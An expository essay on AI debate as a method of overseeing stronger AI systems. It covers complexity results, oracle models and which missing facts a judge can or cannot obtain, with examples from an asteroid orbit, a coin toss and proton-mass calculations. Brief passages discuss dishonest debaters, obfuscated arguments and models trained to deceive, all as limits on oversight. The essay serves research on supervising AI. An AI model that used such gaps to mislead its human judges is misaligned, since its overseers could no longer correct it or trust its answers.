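# Missing knowledge as costly computation or experiment in models of AI oversight

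## How debate works and what an oracle is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their human supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the hope is that the judge can reach correct verdicts on questions well beyond the judge's own ability. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Most of the theory since then comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve.

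A judge may be unable to answer a question because the calculation is too long to follow or because a measurement is missing. Both problems faced anyone asking in January 2026 whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on 22 December 2032. Astronomers find an orbit by a least-squares fit, choosing the path with the smallest total squared error against every recorded position, and then project that path years ahead. Few people can follow the work, although each step is arithmetic that somebody could check. New measurements were also missing, because the asteroid, about 60 metres across, had faded from view in spring 2025. The positions on record left a 4% chance of a lunar impact, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, and anyone who redid the calculation from them would have got about 4% again.

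In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope recorded eight new positions of the asteroid 2024 YR4. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) added them to the fit in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. This reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's predicted 2032 position by a factor of 32, from about 23,000 km to 720 km, and showed that it will miss the Moon's centre by roughly 22,900 km. NASA (2026) attributed the change to better precision, not a shift in the orbit. The asteroid had been on a safe path all along, but earlier observations were not precise enough to show it.

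### The rules of the game

The debate game of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

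The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for instance to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical one that could be true in some settings and false in others.

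The running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns, and the debate ends without anyone discussing the beaches, the Alaskan summer or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because she had committed to Alaska and Bali was already a good enough reply to it.

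The full argument for Bali over Alaska is a tree. Each point has several possible replies, each reply has several of its own, and there are soon more branches than a person could read. A debate follows only one path down this tree, but because an opponent chose the path, it also gives evidence about the branches not taken. Bob could have attacked any of Alice's claims and picked the one he thought weakest. If that claim survives, the others would presumably have survived too. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end, and one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better. The inference depends on the players' skill. If Bob cannot tell which claim is weakest, the survival of the claim he attacks is only weak evidence about the others.

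### Computing, checking and playing

To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program $H$ that reads the question and the debate and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". $H$ must run in polynomial time, which means its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". Which questions $H$ can judge correctly then depends on how much help it receives.

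Without help, the judge can settle the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer, such as whether a number is prime. These questions form the class P.

Suppose now that one AI system may give the judge a proposed solution $x$, which the judge only has to check. The answer to a question $q$ is "yes" if some $x$ passes, written $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. The questions that a judge can settle this way form NP. In the standard example, 3-SAT, the task is to set $n$ true-or-false variables so that a long logical formula comes out true. There are $2^n$ possible settings, but checking one of them is quick. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is unknown. Many researchers assumed that 3-SAT takes time exponential in $n$ until OpenAI published a faster algorithm in October 2026. That algorithm still needs far more than polynomial time and does not carry over to NP problems in general (Computational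 Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

Plenty of questions have no solution that one party can simply hand over. Take the question of whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go. A record of one won game proves nothing, since the opponent might have played differently. The textbook chapter by Arora and Barak (2012), in *Space complexity*, opens with a remark of 1976 by Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan that gives the reason: games are harder than puzzles because the initiative can pass back and forth between the players. In symbols, the judge now needs to know whether

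$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1,$$

or in words, whether Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on, until $H$ accepts. When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions of this form make up the class PSPACE. Its usual definition mentions no games. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

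### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The main theorem of Irving and colleagues is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play, over polynomially many moves, produces the correct answer. The proof uses the standard textbook result that each problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time $H$ for which the answer to $q$ is "yes" exactly when the formula above is true. If this $H$ is the judge, Alice chooses the moves marked $\exists$, and Bob chooses the moves marked $\forall$, then Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, and so exactly when the answer is "yes".

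Counting primes is an example of such a debate. Say Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, her total implies that there are 75 in the upper half. There are only 73, so Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it in the same way. If a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can always point to a false count. After at most ten halvings, Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has to do only some addition and at most one primality test. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, a range far too large for anyone to search, the debate takes 300 halvings.

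The same trick works for any computation with limited memory, and it is the idea behind the textbook result. A machine with $s$ bits of memory (counting its internal settings as memory) has at most $2^s$ states. If it stops, it does so within $2^s$ steps, because otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. Alice states what the memory holds at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the lie. After about $s$ rounds of this, they disagree about a single step of the machine, which the judge checks.

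Debate of this kind also can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A single machine can work out who wins by trying every line of play, keeping only the current one in memory. The course notes *CS332 Lec26* (2019) describe the procedure for one-bit moves. At Alice's turn, the machine tries 0 and then 1 and accepts if either leads to acceptance. At Bob's turn, it accepts only if both do. This can take exponential time but uses little memory, and according to *Lecture 14*, another set of course notes, it works for any board game with compactly describable positions and polynomially many moves. This gives the slogan DEBATE = PSPACE. The mathematics predates its use in AI safety. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers who persuade a polynomial-time verifier (theorists' words for the debaters and the judge) to 1981 work on "alternating"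 machines by Chandra and coauthors.

A judge does not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob either accepts this record or points to one place where a result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the result at that place and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million logic gates, that is about 23 bits, 20 for the pointer and three from Alice's record. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

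All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is partly why Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. A Bob with limited computing power might be sure that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half contains the error. Theorists call an argument like Alice's obfuscated, and Li and colleagues describe such arguments as a major obstacle for earlier work on debate.

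### Facts from outside the computation

In the prime-counting debate, the question determines the answer. Given enough time, the judge could work out anything Alice and Bob know about the primes. The asteroid's position in February 2026, by contrast, appears in neither the question nor the older observations. Irving and colleagues touch on this when they discuss questions too large to show a judge, such as one about a ten-gigapixel image. The debaters may reveal small pieces of the image, but the method works only if they cannot fake those pieces. Irving and colleagues also note that there is no useful debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

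In complexity theory, the standard way to model facts that come from outside is an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step and whose workings nobody in the model can inspect. An oracle machine is a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, that can also write down a string of bits $z$ and receive the oracle's answer $\mathcal{O}(z)$, which is 0 or 1. Each such question is called a query. A measurement with many digits takes one query for each binary digit. The oracle can be any function, including one that no program could compute.

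Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define debate for oracle machines. Both debaters and the judge can query the same $\mathcal{O}$, and the number of queries the judge makes measures the cost of supervision. A debate protocol fixes how an honest Alice, an honest Bob and the judge behave. Two properties make it trustworthy, stated with two probabilities $c$ and $s$, where $c$ is above one half and $s$ below it:

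- **Completeness.** If the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** If the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts down to at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest side may use unlimited computing time in both cases. If neither the protocol nor the oracle involves chance, the honest side always wins, so $c=1$ and $s=0$. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. If an honest debater wins two times in three, the majority verdict of three independent debates is right about 74% of the time, and adding more debates can bring this arbitrarily close to 100%.

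In these definitions, the correct answer is the one that a specified computation would give if it ran to the end with $\mathcal{O}$ answering its queries. If $\mathcal{O}$ returns a person's opinions, a sound debate certifies what a very long and careful human review would have concluded, including any mistakes the reviewers would have made. If $\mathcal{O}$ returns telescope readings, the debate certifies what follows from those readings.

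Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle to represent human judgment as well as search results, observations from a camera or sensor, and the output of other software. Li and colleagues use one for human judgment alone, and report that all earlier theoretical work on debate had also modelled human judgment as a black box. This report calls an oracle a human-judgment oracle if it gives the answers a human judge would give, and an environment oracle if its answers come from the world. A theorem that holds for every $\mathcal{O}$ applies to both kinds.

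The assumption that everyone can query $\mathcal{O}$ is harder to meet when the oracle is a telescope than when it is human judgment. In the training that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, only the judge's queries go to real people. A debater that "queries" the oracle is predicting what a person would say, and a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing may predict that well. But a debater working from the asteroid's old orbit could not have predicted its position as precisely as Webb measured it. The old orbit gave the asteroid's place in the sky to within about 0.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and the telescope then measured it to about 0.05. Getting the answer also took more than one step. De Wit and colleagues found only two usable observing windows in 2026, and three groups among them analysed the images separately to check that their positions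 agreed.

According to the cost argument, a judge could obtain any missing knowledge through enough computation, search or experiment, and an hour of telescope time is the same kind of resource as an hour of a reader's attention. The objection starts from facts that could have been different even if every input to the computation had stayed the same. The asteroid's exact position was such a fact for anyone who had only the 2025 observations, and no amount of debate between Alice and Bob would have shown the judge which of them was right.

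## The argument that a judge's missing knowledge is a matter of cost

An AI that knows something its judge does not know must have got it from somewhere. It worked the fact out, found it in a record, or learned the result of an experiment, and the cost argument holds that the judge could have done the same. With one premise for each route, it runs:

1. If a fact follows from what the judge already has, a finite chain of steps leads to it, and the judge can check every step (derivation).
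2. If somebody has recorded the fact, it lies in a finite collection of records, and the judge can read them one after another (search).
3. If an experiment first revealed the fact, the judge can run that experiment again (experiment).
4. Everything an AI knows came to it by derivation, search or experiment, or by some mixture of them.
5. Steps, records and experiments all have a finite price in time, labour or money.
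6. So any fact that the AI knows and the judge lacks has a finite price at which the judge could have it.

If this argument is right, a theory of debate doesn't need to treat missing facts separately. Looking something up or measuring it would be one more step in a long calculation, and the theorems showing that a judge can check long calculations with little effort should cover that step too.

### What the routes cost

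Deriving an answer can take an infeasible amount of computation even when the procedure is simple. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) takes an example from a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, which asks whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer can settle this by trying every string of up to $n$ symbols. For $n=1000$ and a two-symbol alphabet, there are $2^{1000}$ strings of length 1000 alone, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before any computer can try them all.

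*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) contains an example of search, although it uses the example for another purpose. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the remaining results statistically. If the search turned up 500 studies and a reader spent half an hour on each, the screening would take 250 hours, or about six working weeks. A debater who knows the literature can shorten this by pointing to the studies that matter. But if the debater claims that no good study exists, somebody has to go through all 500 or trust an opponent to have done so.

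Experiments vary greatly in cost, and some are cheap. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson tested the folk claim that soap film can solve a hard computational problem. When two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water, the film is supposed to join the pegs by the shortest possible network of lines. Computing that network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it would be remarkable if soap could do it. A contributor to an internet newsgroup offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which the film had missed the shortest network. Aaronson searched for one and found nothing, so he bought glass plates, copper rods, liquid soap and a few other supplies and, with some patience, ran the experiment himself. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more pegs it failed more often, and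 dipping the same arrangement twice could give two different networks.

Experiments become expensive when they require high precision. *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986), by Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson, considers devices that represent a number by a physical quantity and can detect differences only down to some fixed size. A single dial that distinguishes $2^L$ values must be at least $2^L$ times as long as the smallest difference it can detect, so each further binary digit doubles its minimum length. By this measure, the Webb telescope's fourteenfold improvement in the precision of the asteroid's position added a little under four binary digits.

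If each extra digit doubles the resources needed, resources that grow polynomially yield only a logarithmic number of digits. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports a matching theorem about a less idealised kind of oracle. The computer writes down a question, waits while a physical experiment runs, and receives either the outcome or a time-out if the experiment takes too long. For a broad class of such experiments, a polynomial-time computer gains no more than it would from a hint of logarithmic length.

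### The extended Church-Turing thesis

The derivation premise has a more formal defence. The Church-Turing thesis is usually read as saying that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute. The extended thesis also limits how much longer the Turing machine takes. In the version in *Computing over the Reals*, if a device computes a function in time $T(n)$ on inputs of length $n$, a Turing machine can compute it in time $T(n)^c$ for some constant $c$.

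Theorists have proved such bounds for standard mathematical models of computers, and the exponents are small. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives several examples. A program that takes $T$ steps on a random-access machine, an idealised version of an ordinary computer, needs at most on the order of $T^3$ steps on a Turing machine with several tapes. Applied to physical devices in general, the thesis is a claim about nature that mathematics alone cannot settle. Vergis and colleagues, who called it Strong Church's Thesis, proved it only for a class of machines governed by well-behaved differential equations.

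Quantum computers would be an exception to the classical form of the thesis, so *How Quantum Computers Fail* (2011) distinguishes versions for ordinary, probabilistic and quantum Turing machines. The ordinary version is enough for comparing a person with an AI that runs on conventional chips, unless the brain unexpectedly turns out to exploit quantum effects. The quantum version matters for simulating natural systems, such as molecules, whose behaviour a conventional computer may be unable to reproduce in a reasonable time.

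Brown-Cohen and Irving use the thesis to answer a complaint about their own theorems, which require Alice to write out a computation in steps that a person could judge. A critic might object that some of an AI's reasoning cannot be broken into such steps at all. Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that anyone who accepts the extended thesis cannot make this objection in its strongest form. Human judgment is a computation, and so is whatever the AI does, so the way a person would do the AI's computation can be only polynomially slower. If the AI takes $t$ steps, there is a version in human-judgeable steps of length

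$$T \le t^{c}.$$

Brown-Cohen and Irving apply this argument to reasoning and do not extend it to records or experiments, so it supports the first premise of the cost argument but not the other two.

### Closable in principle and affordable

Brown-Cohen and Irving also give a weaker objection, which their reply does not answer. The thesis sets no upper limit on $c$. They give the example of a polynomial such as $n^{100}$, with which even a two-step AI computation could have a human-judgeable version of $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. In their more realistic example, a model has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. A person may be able to check the rule only by going through all the evidence behind it, which would make $T$ about as large as the training set.

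Even with a far smaller exponent, the long version would take too long for a person to carry out. If the training set contains ten trillion ($10^{13}$) pieces of text and the model's rule of thumb takes a million steps, then $T$ is about $t^{2.2}$. A person who made one judgment per second without sleeping would still need more than 300,000 years to finish the long version.

Debate moves most of this work from the judge to the debaters. With the pointing method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge would read about 47 bits of a computation with ten trillion gates, while Alice would have to write out all ten trillion. In the version with human judgments, the honest debater's work grows like $T\log T$. At a ten-thousandth of a cent per predicted judgment, ten trillion predictions would cost $10 million for one question. For computations too large for even Alice to write out, Brown-Cohen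 and Irving add a second oracle that stands for the AI's own heuristics.

A gap in the judge's knowledge is closable in principle if some finite procedure would close it. It is closable in practice if the judge and the debaters have the resources to complete that procedure while the answer is still useful. The cost argument concludes only that gaps are closable in principle, and Aaronson's 2011 essay gives an example of how weak that conclusion can be. The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43112609}-1$. Anyone can write a program that finds the next prime after it, and the program is certain to finish, because there is always a prime between a number and its double. Yet nobody would say that this makes the next prime known. Aaronson suggests that we count the first prime as known, but not the next, because a fast method writes out the digits of $2^{k}-1$ for any $k$, while nobody had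 a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime.

Polynomial time is only a loose guide to what is practical. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes $n^{10000}$ steps, which counts as efficient, with one that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps, which does not. The exponential algorithm is faster until $n$ reaches about 31 trillion. A theorem that puts a polynomial bound on the resources needed to obtain a missing fact is therefore informative only if the exponent is also known. The extended Church-Turing thesis does not give an exponent for the step from AI reasoning to human judgment.

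### The judge may not have the input

The cost argument has a further problem that an unlimited budget would not solve. The extended thesis compares two machines that work on the same input. Vergis and colleagues are explicit about this: a problem instance is a finite string of bits, and they measure the cost of a computation against the length of that string. Write $x$ for the question together with everything the judge has, and $d$ for whatever else the AI has, such as training data or a sensor reading. If the AI computes $A(x,d)$ in $t$ steps, the thesis guarantees a human-judgeable program $M$ with

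$$M(x,d)=A(x,d)$$

and at most $t^c$ steps. To run $M$, the judge needs $d$. The thesis supplies no program that gets from $x$ alone to the same answer. Where two possible values of $d$ would lead to different answers, there cannot be one, since a program that sees only $x$ must give the same output in both cases. For the asteroid, $x$ contains the observations up to 2025 and $d$ is the eight positions that Webb recorded.

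Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, prove a similar result, that data can let a program solve problems that no amount of computation could solve without it. A simple version of their construction starts with a list of bits $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that no program can compute. The questions are strings of 0s and 1s. If a string has length $n$ and $b_n=1$, the correct answer is "yes" when the string contains an even number of 1s and "no" otherwise. If $b_n=0$, the answers are reversed. No program can answer these questions at every length, because its answers could be used to compute the bits. But a single solved example of length $n$ reveals $b_n$, and an ordinary program can then answer all $2^n$ questions of that length.

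The construction is artificial, and Huang and colleagues concede that nobody can collect uncomputable data in practice, which partly supports the cost argument. They also observe that if the universe worked like a classical computer, an ordinary computer could efficiently compute any data people might collect. But they point out that the universe is quantum mechanical, so measurements may yield data that an ordinary computer could not produce in a reasonable time. A defender of the cost argument can accept this and reply that a quantum computer could produce the data.

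Yet a simulation of nature, on either sort of computer, needs initial conditions. Simulating the asteroid's path would have required its precise position and velocity at some earlier date, which astronomers did not have in January 2026.

The defender's best answer is that the judge should then measure $d$, as the third premise allows. This worked for the asteroid. But this answer gives up the idea that computation could replace the measurement. It also assumes that the measurement is still possible, and a judge can't learn the result of a coin toss that nobody ever shows, however much money they spend.

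### An imitation reproduces the answer, right or wrong

Another way to give the judge $d$ is to hand over the AI itself. A trained model is a long list of numbers, which contain whatever it learned from its data. A large team of clerks could do the same multiplications and additions as the chips do, and here the thesis applies without any problem about inputs. The clerks would end up with the model's answer, for example that the asteroid will miss the Moon, but they would know no more about the asteroid than if they had asked the model. If the model had learned a falsehood, or its developers had trained it to deceive, the clerks would get the same false answer even if they made no arithmetic mistakes.

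A person can check the steps in the clerks' record, but those steps are arithmetic. To decide whether to believe the answer, a judge needs steps that are reasons for it, such as that a certain telescope recorded a certain position, or that a trial assigned its students at random. The cost argument therefore requires a list of reasons, but the extended thesis guarantees only that the arithmetic can be written out with polynomial overhead. A list of reasons might not exist, however much computation is allowed.

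The clerks also start with a finished model, which matters because an efficient program for a task may exist without anyone being able to find it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the suggestion that a fast program that passes the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. The thesis doesn't guarantee that a judge without the trained model could produce one.

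In Brown-Cohen and Irving's model, an answer that matches human judgment cannot be wrong, because human judgment is the oracle that defines the correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal analyses of debate in general as defining correctness by human judgment. This is reasonable when the question is whether a caffeine trial has a "clear" flaw, since clarity depends partly on what readers can see, but it fits poorly when the question is whether caffeine improves learning. If every reader would have passed a trial with fabricated data, the model's correct answer includes that trial.

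### The opposite conclusion from the same thesis

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also start from the extended Church-Turing thesis, in its quantum form, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They reason that if a quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate every physical computer, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. Theorists of debate have mostly assumed that the AI's advantage is computational power of this kind. Lechner and colleagues think the advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the universe that the AI has learned and people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. When such a system appears to solve an NP-hard problem, they say, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur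 in nature.

Besides the thesis, the first part of this reasoning assumes that Turing machines cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Vergis and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption, P ≠ NP. They designed a machine of gears and cams that should solve 3-SAT, but concluded that it could not work with polynomial resources if their thesis, P ≠ NP, and a principle about how the machine moves all hold. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP.

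Lechner and colleagues are probably right about proteins. Aaronson gave a reason long before AlphaFold, in the article that discusses soap films. A protein that folded unpredictably could harm the organism that depended on it, so evolution seems to have favoured proteins that fold reliably. An artificial protein built to encode a hard 3-SAT problem would have no such history, so there would be no particular reason for it to fold as fast. Natural proteins are therefore easy cases, and a program trained on many measured structures can learn what makes them easy.

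The argument is much weaker when extended to AI systems in general. An AI with no exponential advantage over its judge can still have a polynomial or large constant-factor one. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, but a human judge cannot keep up with an AI that reasons a million times faster. An advantage in reasoning also does not have to be one of speed. OpenAI's AI found the faster 3-SAT algorithm that the company published in October 2026, and it needed no new measurements to do so. The paper's theorems do not help decide the matter, because they concern how many mistakes debaters make while learning what an unknown judge will accept.

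Each argument holds up best in a narrow form. Brown-Cohen and Irving give good reasons to think that a person who had everything the AI had could follow its computation with polynomial, though possibly prohibitive, effort. Lechner and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the person has everything the AI had, but they do not show that this accounts for most of the difference between the person and the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes a position in between and predicts that the long-run gap will involve logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge together. I find no evidence on either side that establishes how much each contributes, and the proportions surely vary by subject.

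The sequence of a typical small protein and the laws of physics largely determine its shape, so a judge who doubts a predicted shape can check it with either an enormous simulation or a laboratory measurement. In the asteroid example, the judge would need a measurement.

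## Facts that no computation can supply

An argument called the two-worlds test separates facts that a judge could calculate, such as a small protein's shape, from facts that no calculation could supply, such as the asteroid's exact position for someone who has only the 2025 observations.

### The two-worlds test

Let $x$ stand for everything a computation receives: the question, its stored data and any records it can read. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two possible worlds, meaning two complete ways things could be. Suppose that $x$ is the same in both worlds but that some fact $f$ differs between them:

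$$x(w_1)=x(w_2),\qquad f(w_1)\neq f(w_2).$$

Then no computation that starts from $x$ gets $f$ right in both worlds. A program that makes no random choices gives the same answer in $w_1$ and $w_2$, because it receives the same input in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. If a program makes random choices, the probability of each output still depends only on $x$. If it outputs $f(w_1)$ with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in $w_1$ and at most $1-p$ in $w_2$. Since $p$ and $1-p$ cannot both exceed one half, the program has at most a one-half chance of being right in at least one of the worlds.

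The proof assumes no limit on time or memory, so a faster computer would not help. A fact is world-dependent if such a pair of worlds exists for it. The number of primes below 1,000 is 168 in every possible world, so it is not world-dependent, and the test does not rule out computing it.

World-dependence is always relative to $x$. Once $x$ included the JWST measurements, few worlds remained in which the asteroid was somewhere else.

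The test also allows for good guesses. If 4% was the right probability of an impact given the observations available in January 2026, anyone who answered "it will miss" had a 96% chance of being right.

### A coin that nobody reveals

Debaters may know things that the judge does not. For example, Alice and Bob might both have seen how a coin landed. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate an unrevealed coin, and the two-worlds test proves that no argument, however clever, can pass this knowledge on to the judge.

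The question is whether the coin landed heads. Suppose there were a debate protocol with completeness $c$ above one half and soundness $s$ below it, even though the judge never sees the coin. The protocol gives an honest Alice a way of arguing for heads when the coin shows heads, and an honest Bob a way of arguing for tails when it shows tails. Now let both of them argue in these ways, whatever the coin shows:

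- If the coin shows heads, Alice is honest and Bob is bluffing. By completeness, the judge accepts "heads" with probability at least $c$.
- If the coin shows tails, Bob is honest and Alice is bluffing. By soundness, the judge accepts "heads" with probability at most $s$.

The judge reads the same exchange in both cases, so the probability of accepting is the same. Since $c$ is larger than $s$, that probability cannot be both at least $c$ and at most $s$, so no such protocol exists.

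This holds however intelligent or knowledgeable the debaters are, but it assumes that the liar can say whatever an honest debater would say. If Alice can lift the cup that covers the coin, the judge receives different evidence in the two worlds and the proof no longer applies. A photograph that neither debater could fake would have the same effect.

### Calculating the coin from the laws of physics

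One could object that a coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so a powerful enough computer could calculate how it lands. Irving and colleagues do list simulating physical processes among the problems that debate can solve, using the same repeated halving that settles a dispute about a long computation. The simulation can run for exponentially many steps, as long as each state of the system can be described in polynomial size. The method works only if each state fully determines the next.

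Applied to the coin, this would settle how it landed for a judge who had its exact position, speed and spin as it left the thumb, along with the state of the surrounding air. Call this starting state $s_0$, and let $F$ be the rule that takes the state at one moment to the state at the next. After $t$ steps the state is

$$s_t=F^{t}(s_0).$$

A judge can know $F$ perfectly and still not know $s_0$. Two tosses with slightly different spin can land on different sides, and the judge's information may be consistent with both.

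A computer could work out $s_0$ from an earlier state, such as the state of the thrower's hand a second before the toss, if it had that state. But the earlier state is also a fact about the world that the judge lacks, and the same problem arises for any state further back. Deterministic laws let a computer derive facts about one time from facts about another, but it must be given the facts about some time first. If the laws involve chance, as quantum mechanics does on its standard interpretation, even a complete starting state may not determine the result.

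The extended Church-Turing thesis does not support the objection. The thesis would be in doubt if some physical device computed a function that a Turing machine could not compute in a comparable time. *Computing over the Reals* calls such a device "hard" and notes that a fair coin is not one. Any computer with a source of random numbers can simulate a coin toss, but the simulation gives no information about how a particular real coin landed.

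### The proton's mass

Some facts, including some about the proton, need both calculation and measurement. A proton consists of quarks held together by gluons, and the theory of how these interact is called quantum chromodynamics (QCD). Nobody can solve its equations exactly at the energies that matter inside a proton, so physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, calculate numerically on the grid, repeat with finer grids, and extrapolate to a spacing of zero.

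Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, calculated the masses of the proton and its lighter relatives in this way on supercomputers. The equations contain three numbers that the theory leaves open: the mass of the two lightest quarks (which they treated as equal), the mass of the strange quark, and the strength of the interaction. QCD also predicts only ratios of masses, never a mass in physical units. Dürr and colleagues therefore took three measured masses as inputs, those of particles called the pion, the kaon and the Xi. The last step amounts to

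$$m_N=\left(\frac{m_N}{m_\Xi}\right)_{\text{calculated}}\times\; m_\Xi^{\text{measured}}\approx 0.710\times 1.318\ \text{GeV}\approx 0.936\ \text{GeV},$$

where GeV, short for giga-electronvolt, is a unit that particle physicists use for mass. The statistical error was 0.025 GeV and the systematic error 0.022 GeV. When they used a different particle, the Omega, in place of the Xi, they got 0.953 GeV, with errors of 0.029 and 0.019. The measured value is 0.939.

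The two-worlds test shows why the inputs were necessary. A world with heavier quarks could obey the same equations and contain protons of a different mass, so nobody can derive the proton's mass from the equations alone. Once the three measured masses are fixed, nothing else in the theory can vary, and the rest is computation. Physicists also had to learn the equations themselves from experiments. Dürr and colleagues present the match between computed and measured masses as strong evidence that QCD is the correct theory at these energies.

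More computation has made the result more precise. Hu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Strong Interaction origin of Baryon Masses with Lattice QCD*, obtained 0.9376 GeV with a statistical error of 0.0098 and a systematic error of 0.0065. Combined in quadrature, the errors come to about 1.3%, compared with 3.6% for the earlier calculation with the Xi. But they still needed measured inputs. For instance, they set the pion's mass to its measured value, and they took the length scale of their grid from a review of other calculations, which had to be tied to experiment.

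Strictly speaking, these figures are for the nucleon, an average of the proton and the neutron. Both calculations leave out electromagnetism and the small difference in mass between the up and down quarks. *Measuring Mass Splittings in Baryon SU(2) Multiplets* (2026) describes these simplifications as common, but no longer acceptable in calculations that reach a precision of 1% or better.

Experimenters have measured the nucleon masses to more than ten significant digits, as *High-Precision Scale Setting with the Omega-Baryon Mass and Gradient Flow* (2025) notes, while the calculation is good to about two. A larger computer would narrow the difference, but only up to a point. The Omega's measured mass has an error of a little under 0.02%, and a calculation that uses the Omega to set its scale inherits this error even if it gets the ratio of the nucleon mass to the Omega mass exactly right.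 For the nucleon, the error comes to about 0.0002 GeV. Any further improvement would require a better measurement of the Omega's mass, or of some other quantity that could set the scale.

### Four classes of missing fact

A fact that a judge lacks falls into one of four classes, depending on what would supply it.

| Class | Example | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable from what the judge has | The number of primes below 1,000 | Computation |
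| Derivable from records | The asteroid's positions in February 2026, for someone asking today | A search of the records, then computation |
| Obtainable by a possible experiment | The mass of an object that nobody has weighed | Equipment, labour and time |
| Obtainable by neither | How a coin landed if somebody picked it up before anyone looked | Nothing that the judge could do |

The two-worlds test separates the top row from the other three, where computation on what the judge already has cannot be enough. The cost argument holds, at least in principle, for the first three rows but fails for the last.

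The class of a fact can change with time. Anyone can find out how a coin under a cup landed by lifting the cup, but not after somebody has picked up the coin without looking. Some missed observations can be recovered. If astronomers had failed to observe the asteroid in February 2026, they could have measured it on a later pass and traced its path backwards, because its orbit, unlike the coin, preserves the information. A judge can postpone a calculation and still do it later, but may lose the chance to do an experiment by waiting.

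Lost traces of the past are the clearest examples of the last class. Even an unlimited budget for computation and experiment could not recover the text of a letter that burned before anyone read or copied it. Even if the known laws of physics preserve information, so that the smoke, heat and light from the fire still encode the words, some of that light has left the Earth and no instrument can overtake it.

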